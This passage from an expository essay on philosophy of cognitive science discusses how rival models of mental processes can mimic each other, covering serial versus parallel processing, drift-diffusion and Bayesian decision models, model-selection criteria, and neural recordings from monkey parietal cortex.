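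Anderson also thought that efficiency might show whether the mind uses one code or several. Cooper and Podgorny had found that people recognised polygons with 24 points as quickly as polygons with 6. If people could match shapes of any complexity at once but took longer over longer lists of words, a single-code theory would have to assume that they didn't use their full ability on words. Anderson called this assumption "outrageously inefficient".

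But Anderson doubted the polygon result. The experimenters had moved more points in the complicated polygons to make the wrong answers look equally similar to the right ones, so people could catch the difference by checking a smaller share of the points. He proposed moving the same number of points by the same amount in every polygon. Even if people did use two codes, he saw little hope of showing that one was pictorial and the other verbal.

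Some of Anderson's readers felt that the two theories hardly differ if every operation on a picture has a matching operation on a description, and he agreed. This seems right for someone who only wants to predict behaviour, and Anderson recommended that psychologists look for any model that could predict a wide range of intelligent behaviour. Such a model can still be refuted, and an experiment that refutes it also refutes every equivalent model. But a grid and a list of angles are still different things, and the difference matters to someone who wants to know what the brain does.

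### One at a time or both at once

A similar problem arose in a simpler dispute, over whether people process several items one at a time (serially) or all at once (in parallel). In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg had people memorise a few digits and then judge whether a test digit was among them. Each extra digit they memorised added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered ones in turn. In the early 1970s the psychologist James Townsend showed that parallel processing can produce the same times.

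Suppose a person processes two items in parallel, and the time for each is random, with an exponential distribution and a mean of 200 milliseconds. The chance that a given item is still unfinished after t milliseconds is e^(−t/200). The chance that both are unfinished is

e^(−t/200) · e^(−t/200) = e^(−t/100)

The time until the first item finishes is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 milliseconds. Because each item's time is also exponential, the other item's expected remaining time is still 200 milliseconds, however long it has already taken. Both items are therefore finished after 300 milliseconds on average.

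Now suppose the person processes the items one at a time, in random order, with exponentially distributed stages averaging 100 and then 200 milliseconds. Each item is again equally likely to finish first. The time to the first finish and the further time to the second have the same distributions as before, and are independent of each other in both models. The models therefore give the same probabilities for which item finishes when, so collecting more finishing times would never distinguish them.

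A similar argument applies to Sternberg's result. If a person compares four digits at once with a fixed capacity shared among them, each comparison runs at a quarter of full speed and might take 152 milliseconds on average at that speed. The first comparison finishes after an average of 38 milliseconds, the remaining three then share the capacity, and the next finishes an average of 38 milliseconds later. All four are done after 152 milliseconds on average, the same as if the person had compared the digits one at a time at 38 milliseconds each.

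The serial model requires stranger assumptions when the items differ in difficulty. Suppose that in the parallel process, item A takes 100 milliseconds on average and item B takes 300. Item A then finishes first 75% of the time, and the first finish comes after 75 milliseconds on average, whichever item it is. A serial process can match this only if it starts with A, the easier item, 75% of the time, even though it has not yet processed either one. Its first stage must also take 75 milliseconds on average, whether it handles A or B.

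If B were as easy as A, the first item would be finished after 50 milliseconds. In the serial model, making B harder therefore lengthens the first stage from 50 to 75 milliseconds, even when A is processed first. A psychologist may reasonably find this implausible, but only by assuming that the difficulty of one item doesn't affect the time a person spends on the other.

### Slowing one process at a time

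That assumption underlies a method for telling serial from parallel processing. Sternberg introduced an early version, the additive-factors method, in 1969, and Townsend and Georgie Nozawa developed a more powerful one in 1995. The experimenter finds two factors that each slow a single process, then tests every combination. For example, people might press a key when they see a light on the left or the right, and the experimenter might make each light dim or bright.

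Let L stand for a dim light, which people detect slowly, and H for a bright one. LH is the mean response time when the left light is dim and the right one is bright. The interaction contrast is

contrast = LL − LH − HL + HH

In a serial process the times for the two lights add up, so dimming the left one adds the same delay whether the right one is dim or bright. Suppose the mean times for LL, LH, HL and HH are 700, 600, 600 and 500 milliseconds. Dimming either light always adds 100 milliseconds, so the contrast is 700 − 600 − 600 + 500 = 0, as serial models predict.

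If the last mean is 550 instead, the contrast is 700 − 600 − 600 + 550 = +50. Dimming one light now adds 50 milliseconds if the other is bright and 100 if the other is dim, which is evidence against serial processing.

Parallel models predict a positive or a negative contrast, depending on when the person can respond. The table shows the average time to finish if the detection time for each light is exponentially distributed, with a mean of 300 milliseconds for a dim light and 150 for a bright one.

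| Process | LL | LH | HL | HH | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both lights needed | 600 | 450 | 450 | 300 | 0 |
| Parallel, either light enough | 150 | 100 | 100 | 75 | +25 |
| Parallel, both lights needed | 450 | 350 | 350 | 225 | −25 |

If detecting either light is enough to respond, a bright light largely makes up for a dim one, so the response is especially slow when both are dim. If the person has to detect both, one dim light already delays the response, and dimming the other adds less delay. The result of +50 therefore suggests that people process the lights in parallel and respond to whichever they detect first, but it would also fit a process that pools the evidence from both lights into one total.

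Townsend and Nozawa calculated the contrast for the whole distribution of response times as well as for the means, which can separate processes with the same mean contrast. For instance, a serial process has a mean contrast of zero whether the person stops after one light or checks both. But the contrast in the proportion of responses still to come is zero at every moment if the person stops after one light, and negative at short times and positive at long ones if the person checks both.

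The method needs a lot of data, because the contrast combines the errors in four averages. Suppose response times in each condition have a standard deviation of 150 milliseconds. With 100 trials per condition, the standard error of the contrast is 30 milliseconds, so a result of +50 milliseconds could easily be noise. With 400 trials per condition, the standard error is 15 milliseconds, and the same result is much more convincing.

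A contrast of zero doesn't prove that the stages are separate, either. James McClelland showed in 1979 that the two factors can still have almost additive effects when one process starts using another's results before they are complete.

The most important assumption is that each factor affects only one process. If dimming the left light also changes how long people take to detect the right one, a serial process can produce a contrast of +50. The serial model that mimics a parallel one violates this assumption because its first stage depends on the difficulty of both items. Experimenters can make the assumption more credible by choosing factors carefully, but they cannot confirm it from four average times.

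### Running totals and probabilities

In 2014, Sebastian Bitzer and colleagues showed how to translate between the drift-diffusion model and a competing Bayesian model, which tracks a probability instead of a running total of evidence. In 2017, Pouyan Fard and colleagues extended the translation to versions whose parameters vary from trial to trial.

The central idea is easy to show. Suppose white and black screens are equally common, every trial is equally difficult, and the total x is positive when the evidence so far favours white. Bayes' rule gives

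probability of white = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vx/s²))

With v = s = 1, a total of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a total of 0.5 to 73%, and a total of 1 to 88%. So stopping when the total reaches 1 or −1 is the same as stopping when either answer reaches 88%.

The formula serves as f in Anderson's construction, because it pairs each total with exactly one probability. The models still differ in more than name. Gamboa points out that they have different mathematical structures, with different numbers of parameters.

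The match between totals and probabilities also depends on the trials being equally difficult. Suppose instead that half the trials are easy, with a drift of 2, and half are hard, with a drift of 0.5, and that the person doesn't know which kind the current trial is. A total of 1 after a quarter of a second makes white about 90% likely, but the same total after 2 seconds makes it only about 75% likely, because slower progress suggests a hard trial, on which a total of 1 is weaker evidence.

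Someone who waits for a fixed probability would therefore sometimes keep looking when someone who waits for a fixed total would answer. In principle, their choices and response times could reveal which rule they use. But a defender of the running total could let the bounds move during the trial to always match the same probability, and the two models would make the same predictions again. Each such change makes a model more flexible, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

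Gamboa reports that Bitzer and colleagues defended their model partly because it specifies how the brain turns visual input into evidence. Fard and colleagues found that describing the input more precisely improved the fit. This result supports giving a model the details of each stimulus, but it is weaker evidence that the brain calculates probabilities, because a drift-diffusion model could use the same details if its drift changed with the stimulus.

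### Perfect data and the search for a process

Even if researchers had every relevant observation, without error, and only one acceptable theory fitted them, they might still be unable to find that theory. Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *How hard is cognitive science?* by imagining a scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who has an error-free list of situations and a system's behaviour in each. Her task is to describe an algorithm, of a kind the system could use, that would produce the listed behaviour.

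If her description can be any length, then for some of the languages she might write it in, no procedure can solve every case of this problem. Limiting the length, for example to what would fit in a journal article, makes the problem solvable in principle, because there are a finite number of descriptions to check. But Rich and colleagues proved that for some languages the problem is still intractable, meaning that no procedure can solve every case in a time that grows reasonably slowly with the amount of data. This is true even if every candidate algorithm runs quickly.

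For example, a procedure whose number of steps doubles with each added observation needs about 10³⁰ steps for 100 observations, while fewer than 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the universe began. Accepting a description that fits only half the data doesn't make the general problem tractable. Neither does assuming that the system has few internal states and follows simple rules, so the problem can arise even for machines like Moore's.

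Checking a proposed description is much easier than finding one. If Dr. Conjectura happens on an algorithm that fits, she can confirm that it does in a reasonable time. Because checking is easy, the intractability result has to rely on the widely held but unproven assumption that some problems with easily checked answers can't be solved quickly.

The result also concerns the hardest cases in some languages, so it doesn't show that any particular system is beyond explanation. Hodgkin and Huxley already knew a great deal about ions and membranes, and did not search through every possible set of equations. Rich and colleagues conclude only that no fixed, efficient set of rules can replace scientific judgement. They recommend that the field support many different approaches, because a fixed number of procedures running side by side cannot solve an intractable problem either.

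This difficulty is separate from mimicry, because it makes it hard to find even one process that fits. A researcher may face both, because an algorithm can fit every observation without being the one the system uses. A scientist studying the lamp might find the two-state design, check it against every recorded press, and still be wrong about how the box works.

### Which ties new data can break

Whether a tie is permanent depends on what data the investigator may collect. Pressing the button will never break the tie between the two-state and four-state boxes, but opening them could.

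Anderson made the same exception for the brain. He imagined researchers finding a grid of activity on its surface that corresponded to a picture of an object, and thought it would be unreasonable to dismiss such a finding. But he considered it unlikely and had little faith in indirect evidence. For example, damage to the right side of the brain tends to impair performance on spatial tasks. That side might store pictures, but it might equally store propositions about visual things, or only the procedures for using them.

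Experimenters can distinguish serial from parallel processing sooner, because they can vary the difficulty of each item separately. Mixing easy and hard trials can also help them distinguish the running total from the probability. In both cases, the new data help only if theorists limit their models. If a serial theorist lets every stage depend on every item, or a drift-diffusion theorist moves the bounds freely, the competing models again predict the same behaviour, and more experiments of the same kind will not separate them.

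Some ties, such as the one between different units for the running total, would remain even with a complete record of the brain. But the limits on stages and bounds are claims about the system that may be false. Psychologists can test some of these claims with more behavioural experiments, but they need measurements taken between the stimulus and the response to test the others.

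## Does a good fit support the steps in between?

If several models fit people's responses equally well, the fit supports them all equally. More responses of the same kind don't help distinguish between the models, but a single measurement of the intermediate process can.

### How rivals share the credit

Some invented numbers illustrate the sharing. Suppose three models of how a person chooses between two options each start with a probability of one third. In model A the person keeps a running total of the evidence, in model B they update a probability, and in model C they guess. On every trial, A and B both assign a probability of 0.6 to the person's actual choice, and C assigns it 0.5.

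Under Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it. The ratio for A against C is 1.2, so 1,000 trials multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 80 digits. The ratio for A against B is 1, so the same trials leave those odds at 1 to 1, however badly C does.

The probability of A still rises from one third to one half as C drops out, though observing more choices can't raise it further. The probability that people combine evidence over time, which is part of both A and B, rises from two thirds to nearly one. But that depends on one of the three models being true, which is a large assumption when nobody has thought of every alternative.

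Suppose a researcher measures something about the intermediate process and gets a result that has probability 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B. The odds move to 3 to 1 in favour of A. If the result had not appeared, they would have moved to 7 to 1 in favour of B. This one measurement helps distinguish A from B, which 1,000 choices could not do. But B's supporters can erase the difference if they are free to adjust B afterwards until the result also has probability 0.9 under B.

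### What a good fit leaves out

Psychologists have often supported a theory by showing that its equations can fit the data. Roberts and Pashler called this a mistake in *How persuasive is a good fit* (2000). They argued that a good fit doesn't show how much else the theory could have fitted, how variable the data are, or how likely other results were.

The drift-diffusion model shows why all three matter. Suppose an experimenter can subtract the time that seeing and pressing take. If v and a are free, the model can match any accuracy between 50% and 100% together with any mean decision time, so a perfect fit to those two numbers is guaranteed.

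When the person hurries and only the bound may change, the data can contradict the model. At 73% correct, the model allows a mean decision time of 0.23 seconds but not, say, 0.4.

How much a successful prediction supports a theory depends on how precise the data are. A measured time of 0.25 seconds with a standard error of 0.02 firmly rules out 0.4, but with a standard error of 0.15 it hardly does. The support also depends on whether 0.4 was ever likely. If every plausible theory of hurried decisions gives a time close to 0.23, the success doesn't favour this one. Roberts and Pashler wanted researchers to work out which results a theory rules out, check how firmly the data rule them out too, and ask whether plausible alternative results would have contradicted the theory.

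They also claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in 2002 that theories should begin, but not end, with a good fit, and offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work on the planets. Roberts and Pashler answered in *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* that Kepler's work and the two other examples from outside psychology were cases of good practice, because it was clear which data would have contradicted them. They found flaws in the three psychological examples.

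The answer about Kepler is fair, since most conceivable paths through the sky are not ellipses. But it makes the historical claim very hard to refute, because a counterexample now has to be a theory that lasted even though nobody could tell whether its early fits might have failed. The advice about testing doesn't depend on the historical claim, and others have since made that advice more exact. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, compares the results a theory predicts before anyone sees the data with the results that are plausible regardless of the theory. The test is strong if the theory predicts only a small part of the plausible range.

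Roberts later complained, in Science 2.0's *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, that psychologists were still relying on fits in the old way.

### When the wrong model fits best

The textbook chapter *Model Comparison* recounts how a psychologist writing as "Sue Do Nihm" of "Chang Ri Law University" jokingly announced in 1976 that sensation is always a polynomial function of a stimulus's intensity. A polynomial with enough terms can fit any set of measurements perfectly. Ten coefficients are enough for ten measurements, but the curve may swing wildly between the points.

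The curve has fitted the noise in the measurements along with the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. The chapter demonstrates this with 20 artificial, noisy data points from a polynomial of order three. Polynomials of increasing order fit 18 of the points increasingly well, but their predictions of the other two were best at about order three and then got much worse.

Myung (2000), in *The importance of complexity in model selection*, drew the consequence for psychology. Choosing the model that fits best leads to an unnecessarily complex one, which may have no interpretable relation to the underlying process. Simulations show how often this can happen, because whoever generates the data knows which model produced them. One used three formulas for a quantity that declines with time t, as memory does:

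- M1: (1 + t)^(−a)
- M2: (b + t)^(−a)
- M3: (1 + bt)^(−a)

Each formula generated 1,000 small, noisy datasets. The table shows the percentage of datasets for which each selection method picked the formula that generated them.

| Method | Data from M1 | Data from M2 | Data from M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0% | 97% | 70% |
| Akaike information criterion | 79% | 97% | 70% |
| Minimum description length | 86% | 92% | 92% |

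M1 never had the best fit, even when it was the right answer. The other two are identical to M1 when b is 1, so they can always fit at least as well, and because of noise, some other value of b almost always fits slightly better.

The Akaike information criterion corrects for this by adding 2 to a model's misfit score for every free parameter. This correctly identifies M1 in most cases but doesn't help separate M2 from M3, because both have two parameters. Minimum description length also takes into account how many different patterns a formula can produce. It does much better on data from M3 and slightly worse on data from M2.

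Different penalties can also lead to different choices of model. For each parameter, the Bayesian information criterion adds the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 observations. An extra parameter that improves the misfit score by 5 therefore improves the total score under Akaike's rule but worsens it under the Bayesian criterion. Gamboa points out that no selection method is best in every case.

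A complexity penalty can't separate models A and B if they predict the same choices and are equally complex. If B had one more parameter, the penalty would favour A, but only because A is simpler. The two-state box was likewise the simpler account of Moore's lamp.

*Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2000) recommends a harder test than a penalty. Researchers often fit a model to one sample and check it against another from the same experiment. Busemeyer and Wang instead check it against an experiment with a new design. For example, a researcher could fit a model to decisions about faint and bright images, then use it to predict decisions about images in between. A formula that had only fit the noise would probably fail this test. But Models A and B would still be tied unless their predictions happened to differ under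 the new design.

### Predicting the step as well as the response

A process prediction is useful here because it can fail even when the prediction of the response succeeds. To ensure this, Jarecki and colleagues add a condition they call separability. The modeller has to derive the prediction about the intermediate stage from the input, not from the response.

They apply their criteria to a heuristic for a bargaining game. One player, the proposer, chooses between two fixed ways of dividing some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. According to the heuristic, the second player asks up to three questions:

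1. Is the offer larger than the proposer's own share? If so, accept.
2. Is it the larger of the two offers the proposer could have made? If so, accept.
3. Is it the offer this player would have made in the proposer's place? If so, accept. Otherwise, reject.

Suppose the proposer offers 2 out of 10. Under the heuristic, the player accepts at the second question if the only alternative was to offer nothing, but has to go on to the third if the alternative was to offer 5. The heuristic therefore predicts a faster answer in the first case. Response times could contradict the heuristic even if it predicted every acceptance and rejection correctly.

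The order in which people look things up provides another test. An experimenter can hide each amount in a box on a screen and record which boxes the player opens. Players who use the heuristic should look at the two shares first, and at the alternative offer only if the first question hasn't settled their choice. Errors can also provide evidence in tasks with a correct answer, because people who stop at the first decisive fact should go wrong when all the other facts point the other way.

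Linear models of judgement do worse on these criteria. An equal-weighting model, which adds up the facts, has no intermediate stage and makes no prediction about the process. Robyn Dawes, who made the case for such models, did not claim that people compute the sum. A model with a separate weight for each fact looks more like a process, but researchers usually estimate the weights from the judgements the model is supposed to explain. Jarecki and colleagues call this kind of model a measurement model.

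A modeller could add assumptions to the linear formula to predict the steps in between. One option is to set the weights in advance, for instance from how visually prominent each fact is, and then predict where people will look. Another is to assume that people add the facts one at a time. In Hoffman's study of intelligence judgements, people should then look at all nine facts about each person and take about equally long whatever the facts were. If they had to choose the more intelligent of two people, they should make most of their errors when the two sums are close. Experiments can test each of these predictions, but the predictions come from the added assumptions, not from the linear formula.

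Passing the criteria doesn't make a model true. In a study of forgiveness that Jarecki and colleagues cite, a weighted sum and a heuristic both predicted people's decisions well but predicted poorly how people acquired the information. When this happens, mainly the intermediate stage needs rethinking. When a model gets the process right but the responses wrong, the fault could be anywhere. If one model does better on responses and another on the process, Jarecki and colleagues suggest that researchers consider merging them.

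Gamboa adds that most process predictions are still about behaviour. Opening a box is a behaviour, just like pressing a key, and more than one process could lead to it. For example, a player might open the boxes in the heuristic's order and then add up the contents. But a player who never opens a box cannot have weighed what was in it, so a record of which boxes were opened can rule out processes that the choices alone could not. The boxes may also change the process, because people have to look things up one at a time.

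### Testing one hypothesis at a time

Process data don't remove Duhem's problem, because a prediction about a step also depends on other assumptions. In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues give the example of a game meant to measure alertness. Players may do worse after drinking coffee only because it makes some of them jittery.

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour suggested a way to limit this problem. He accepted that every test relies on other assumptions, but denied that the result must bear on all of them equally. In his method, called bootstrapping, an investigator uses some parts of a theory to calculate from the data the quantities that appear in another part. The data support that part only if the calculated quantities agree with it and different data could have made them disagree.

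The drift-diffusion model can illustrate the method. Suppose easy and hard trials come in random order, and the hypothesis is that people use the same bound for both. They are 98% correct on easy trials, with a response-time variance of 0.103, and 88% correct on hard trials, with a variance of 0.342.

1. For the easy trials, accuracy gives va/s² = 2 and the variance gives v/s = 2. Dividing one by the other gives a/s = 1.
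2. For the hard trials, accuracy gives va/s² = 1 and the variance gives v/s = 1, so a/s is again 1.

The two estimates of the bound agree, which supports the hypothesis because they could have disagreed. If the variance on the hard trials had been 0.1, for example, the second estimate would have been 0.74. The same data don't support setting s to 1, because no result could have counted against that choice.

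In *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, Myrvold and Harper (2002) argue that Akaike's criterion cannot be the whole of scientific method. They also want theories to turn phenomena into accurate measurements that agree with one another. Two models with equally good Akaike scores may differ in how well they do this.

Bootstrapping reduces the problem of holism but doesn't solve it. The calculation assumed that faint and clear images produce the same amount of noise. If they don't, the estimates could disagree even though the bound is constant, or agree because the noise and the bound both changed. Glymour proposed testing each assumption in turn with the help of others, using varied evidence so that the same mistake is unlikely to affect every test. In 1983 the philosopher David Christensen showed that Glymour's original rules allowed evidence to support unrelated claims,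 and Glymour revised them.

The calculation also depended on the assumption that evidence accumulates to a bound, so it could not test that assumption separately. To test the running total x in the same way, researchers would have to estimate x from data without assuming that it exists.

### Can formal modelling cure the "theory crisis"?

In 2019 the psychologists Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky argued that many theories in their field are too weak to imply the hypotheses that researchers test. A failed prediction is then only weak evidence against the theory, because researchers can blame one of the many assumptions they had to add to derive it. Psychologists now call this problem the "theory crisis", and many recommend formal modelling, which means translating a verbal theory into mathematics, logic or computer code.

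Supporters of formal theories expect several benefits. Writing the equations forces researchers to state assumptions that a verbal theory leaves vague. They can then deduce exactly what the theory predicts, and run it on a computer to see whether it produces the phenomenon. The theory also gives precise numerical predictions that few other theories would make. Some supporters add that such a prediction would be unlikely to come true if any of the assumptions were false, so a success supports all of them.

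Oude Maatman (2025), in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, agrees that modelling is useful but argues that it is neither sufficient nor necessary to solve the crisis. He describes the crisis as a high degree of holist and contrastive underdetermination. Precise predictions leave fewer rival theories that could have made the same successful prediction, but they require precise and valid measurements. Without these, researchers can blame any failed prediction on the measurements, and critics can attribute any successful one to them too.

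Oude Maatman's example of stress shows why equations don't establish what a measurement means. If stress is a state of the body, the hormone cortisol may measure it directly. If stress is a feeling, cortisol is an indirect measure at best. A model could predict a stress level of 0.7 without specifying which kind of stress the number refers to. Donald Robinaugh and other supporters propose to formalise theories of measurement as well, to make hidden assumptions visible. Oude Maatman replies that a visible assumption may still be false, and that better instruments require a better idea of what they are supposed to measure.

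He argues that modelling is unnecessary because verbal theories can also make risky predictions. For example, a verbal theory can predict a pattern of effects across experimental conditions, not just the direction of a single effect. It can also predict a particular structure, such as the double helix that biologists predicted for DNA.

Both points seem right, but the debate tends to neglect another use of formal models. Townsend needed equations to show that serial and parallel processing can produce identical response times, and he and Nozawa needed them again to design experiments that could distinguish the two.

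The relevance of a finding can be a matter of degree, although Oude Maatman claims otherwise. He is right that an invalid measure gives no evidence, but researchers seldom know for certain whether a measure is valid. Suppose there is an even chance that the process measurement favouring model A was invalid, and that an invalid measurement would have given the same result half the time. The result then has probability 0.7 under A and 0.4 under B, so the odds are 1.75 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Refitting the two models to the same choices would not change these odds, but evidence that the measure is valid would move them back towards 3 to 1.

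## What links a posited process to measured brain activity

A brain recording can help researchers choose between models of a decision only if they can say which activity corresponds to which step. The drift-diffusion model doesn't mention neurons, and a recording alone doesn't show which step a neuron performs. Linking the two requires a further hypothesis, which may be false even if the model predicts well and the recording is accurate. Neuroscientists have spent about thirty years testing the hypothesis that certain cells in the monkey's parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, represent the running total x.

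### Linking propositions

In 1984 the vision scientist Davida Teller classified linking propositions, which are claims that a given measured activity corresponds to a given posited process. Movshon (2013), in *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"*, quotes her form for the testable ones, in which people perceive something "whenever the set of neurons Y is in the set of states Z". For the drift-diffusion model, the claim might be that x has a certain value whenever a certain group of cells fires at a certain rate.

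*On Building a Bridge Between Brain and Behavior* (Schall, 2004) uses data on eye movements to examine the limits of claims that link a posited process to brain activity. *Accumulators, Neurons, and Response Time* (Schall, 2019) distinguishes three such claims by strength. The weakest is analogy, which means that the neural activity looks like the modelled process. The next is similarity, which means that the two vary together. The strongest is identity, which means that the activity is the process, as physiologists now say that the nerve impulse is an exchange of ions across a membrane. To support a claim of identity, researchers must show that the cells have suitable inputs and outputs, and that the activity matches the process in timing, duration and size.

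Teller also assumed that one set of neurons, which she called the bridge locus, is the immediate basis of perception. Movshon doubts that this idea is still useful. Anatomists have found at least two thirds of the possible connections between visual areas, so information can take many routes. Likewise, x may be spread over several areas.

The table lists the kinds of evidence for a linking proposition from weakest to strongest.

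| Evidence | What researchers may infer |
|---|---|
| The activity occurs when the process should | The cells may take part, but so may any others active at that time |
| It varies with the model's variable across conditions | The cells carry information about the variable, or about something that varies with it |
| It tracks the variable on single trials | The match is not a product of averaging, though the activity may still be a copy |
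| Changing it changes behaviour as the model predicts | The activity can influence the behaviour in the way the model requires |
| The predicted change is one that rival accounts rule out | The evidence favours this process over those rivals |

Showing that brain activity tracks a posited process is not enough to link the two, because a signal that merely copies the process can track it perfectly. In *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, van Bree (2023) gives the example of a speedometer, whose pointer predicts a car's speed very accurately but does nothing to move the car. He adds that even causal evidence only locates a mechanism until someone explains how its parts interact.

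### Working backwards from an active region

Brain-imaging researchers often rely on the weakest kind of evidence. They infer that people are using a mental process because a region they associate with it is active during a task. The psychologist Russell Poldrack pointed out in 2006 that the strength of this reasoning, called reverse inference, depends on how often the region is active when people are not using the process.

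His example was Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that is known for its role in language. In a database of imaging results, it was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language, or 19%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that a new task involves language, and then finds activity in Broca's area. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to

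0.19 / (0.19 + 0.085) = 69%

If the researcher's confidence had started at 10%, it would have risen only to about 20%. These figures also depend on which tasks experimenters chose to study and where they drew the region's borders.

The philosopher Edouard Machery defended reverse inference in 2014 by treating it as a comparison between two hypotheses about a particular task. Researchers usually want to make this comparison, and for that they need only know how probable the activity is under each hypothesis. Suppose a region has a 60% chance of being active under one theory of moral judgement and a 20% chance under a rival. Activity then favours the first theory by 3 to 1, even if a hundred unrelated tasks also activate the region.

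Machery's defence works when both theories assign such probabilities. But a theory of moral judgement doesn't predict activity in any brain region without a linking proposition, so the 60% and 20% figures are only as reliable as the evidence for that proposition.

### Ramps in the parietal cortex

The parietal work began with a clearer prediction. In 1996 the neuroscientists Shadlen and Newsome described recordings from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of monkeys judging which way a patch of dots was moving. Some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The experimenters placed one target in the LIP cell's response field, the part of the visual field to which that cell responds. Some of the cells carried signals related to the monkey's upcoming choice.

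The monkeys in that study could not choose when to answer, but Roitman and Shadlen (2002), in *Response of Neurons in the Lateral Intraparietal Area*, let two monkeys answer as soon as they were ready, and recorded from 54 cells. Boahen (2013), in *BioE332 Lecture 2*, reprints results from the study, in which correct choices of the target in the cell's field took 795 milliseconds on average when 3.2% of the dots moved together, and 409 when 51.2% did. Before the monkey chose that target, the cells' average firing rate climbed, faster when the motion was stronger. Just before the eyes moved, the rate reached about the same level regardless of the motion's strength. This is how x should behave as it approaches a bound.

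The match shows that LIP cells carry information related to the decision. But attention and the plan to move the eyes may also build up faster when the motion is clear. Schall notes that when monkeys search for an odd item among several, LIP cells seem to represent how much each item stands out. In his view, the cells therefore supply evidence in the search task but accumulate it in the motion task.

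The climb in LIP also starts surprisingly late, at about 200 milliseconds. Cells in the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, distinguish the two directions after about 100 milliseconds. Schall suspects that a brief dip in LIP firing hides an earlier start, because the climb begins sooner in a deeper structure whose cells don't show the dip.

The ramps in firing rate also don't distinguish the running-total account from the Bayesian one. The firing rate alone doesn't show whether the common level reached before the eye movement represents a fixed total of evidence or a fixed probability of being right.

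### Steps that average into ramps

Average firing rates might not show what happens in a single decision. Suppose a cell jumps from 20 to 60 spikes per second at a moment that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 200 and 600 milliseconds. By 300 milliseconds it has jumped on a quarter of the trials, so the average is 30 spikes per second. The average reaches 40 at 400 milliseconds and 50 at 500. It rises in a straight line, even though the cell's rate changes in a single jump on each trial.

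One cell's spikes are too sparse for researchers to see by eye whether its hidden firing rate jumps. In a 50-millisecond window, the cell would fire about once before the jump and three times after it, with random variation of roughly one or two spikes. Researchers therefore have to compare statistical models of the hidden rate.

In 2015, Kenneth Latimer and colleagues fitted two models to the activity of LIP cells. In one, the firing rate drifts, with random variation, until it reaches a bound. In the other, it makes a single jump. The jumping model better described roughly three quarters of the cells that signalled the choice. Shadlen and several colleagues objected in 2016 that the analysis rested on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and that the jumping model explained other existing data less well. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) also defended gradual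 accumulation. Latimer's group answered that it had claimed only to describe the spike trains. The exchange was still going in 2017.

In a later and more informative analysis, published in 2019, David Zoltowski, Latimer and colleagues gave the ramping model a resting rate above zero and let its output level off at high values. The model then accounted for about as many cells as the jumping model. Neither change concerns whether evidence accumulates gradually, yet together they removed most of the jumping model's advantage. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022), the neuroscientist Chandramouli Chandrasekaran has likewise shown that incidental variation in a cell's activity can lead researchers to select the wrong model.

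### Watching a single decision

Recording many cells at once works better. If 100 cells like the one above all jumped together, a 50-millisecond window would contain about 100 spikes before the jump and 300 after it. If the cells' noise were independent, these counts would typically vary by only about 10 and 17 spikes, so a jump would be easy to tell from a ramp.

In 2024, Natalie Steinemann and colleagues published recordings of this kind, made with probes that could pick up hundreds of LIP cells. On single trials, the pooled activity drifted towards a choice and fluctuated along the way, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. These fluctuations also helped predict what the monkey would choose and when. The signal came mainly from the small subset of cells whose response fields covered a target.

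The model also predicts that, if x contains all the evidence so far, its value after 300 milliseconds adds no information about the choice once its value after 500 is known. Steinemann and colleagues found that the later activity accounted for much of the earlier activity's relation to the choice and its timing. A signal that only reflected the monkey's general alertness would not be expected to do this.

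Averages can also make different processes look alike. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023), Gabriel Stine and colleagues recorded from LIP and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger eye movements, over 19,749 trials in two monkeys. The average activity in the two areas was similar, but on single trials LIP activity drifted and wandered while the colliculus produced bursts. The team suggested that the bursts detect when the signal in LIP has reached the bound. When they silenced part of the colliculus, LIP activity kept building up for longer, as expected if the detector is impaired.

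In these tasks, the monkey makes a single eye movement that shows both what it has decided and that it has finished deciding. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* describes an experiment that separates the two. The monkeys first looked at a neutral blue target, which stopped the moving dots, and later looked at a red target to give their answer. The recordings cover 3,566 LIP cells in two monkeys. As the title indicates, the decision involved more than one representation in the parietal cortex. The familiar ramp may therefore combine signals that occur together in the usual task.

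### Changing the activity

If LIP activity is x, pushing it towards one bound should change both the choices and how long they take. With v = a = s = 1, starting the total at 0.1 instead of 0 raises choices of the favoured answer from 88% to 91% when that answer is right, and from 12% to 15% when it is wrong. Choices of the favoured answer also become faster, and choices of the other answer become slower.

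In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) passed a weak current through clusters of LIP cells. The monkeys chose the target in the stimulated cells' field more often and more quickly, and were slower to choose the other target. The current never triggered an eye movement by itself. This shows that activity in LIP can influence the decision, but the current may have acted through other areas connected to LIP.

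In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues recorded from LIP and MT in monkeys judging motion, then temporarily silenced each area with a drug. LIP cells predicted the monkeys' choices much better than MT cells did, but silencing MT badly impaired performance, while silencing LIP had no measurable effect on it. The drug had worked in LIP, because it changed which targets the monkeys picked when they could choose freely. Katz and colleagues concluded that the decision signals in LIP might be secondary.

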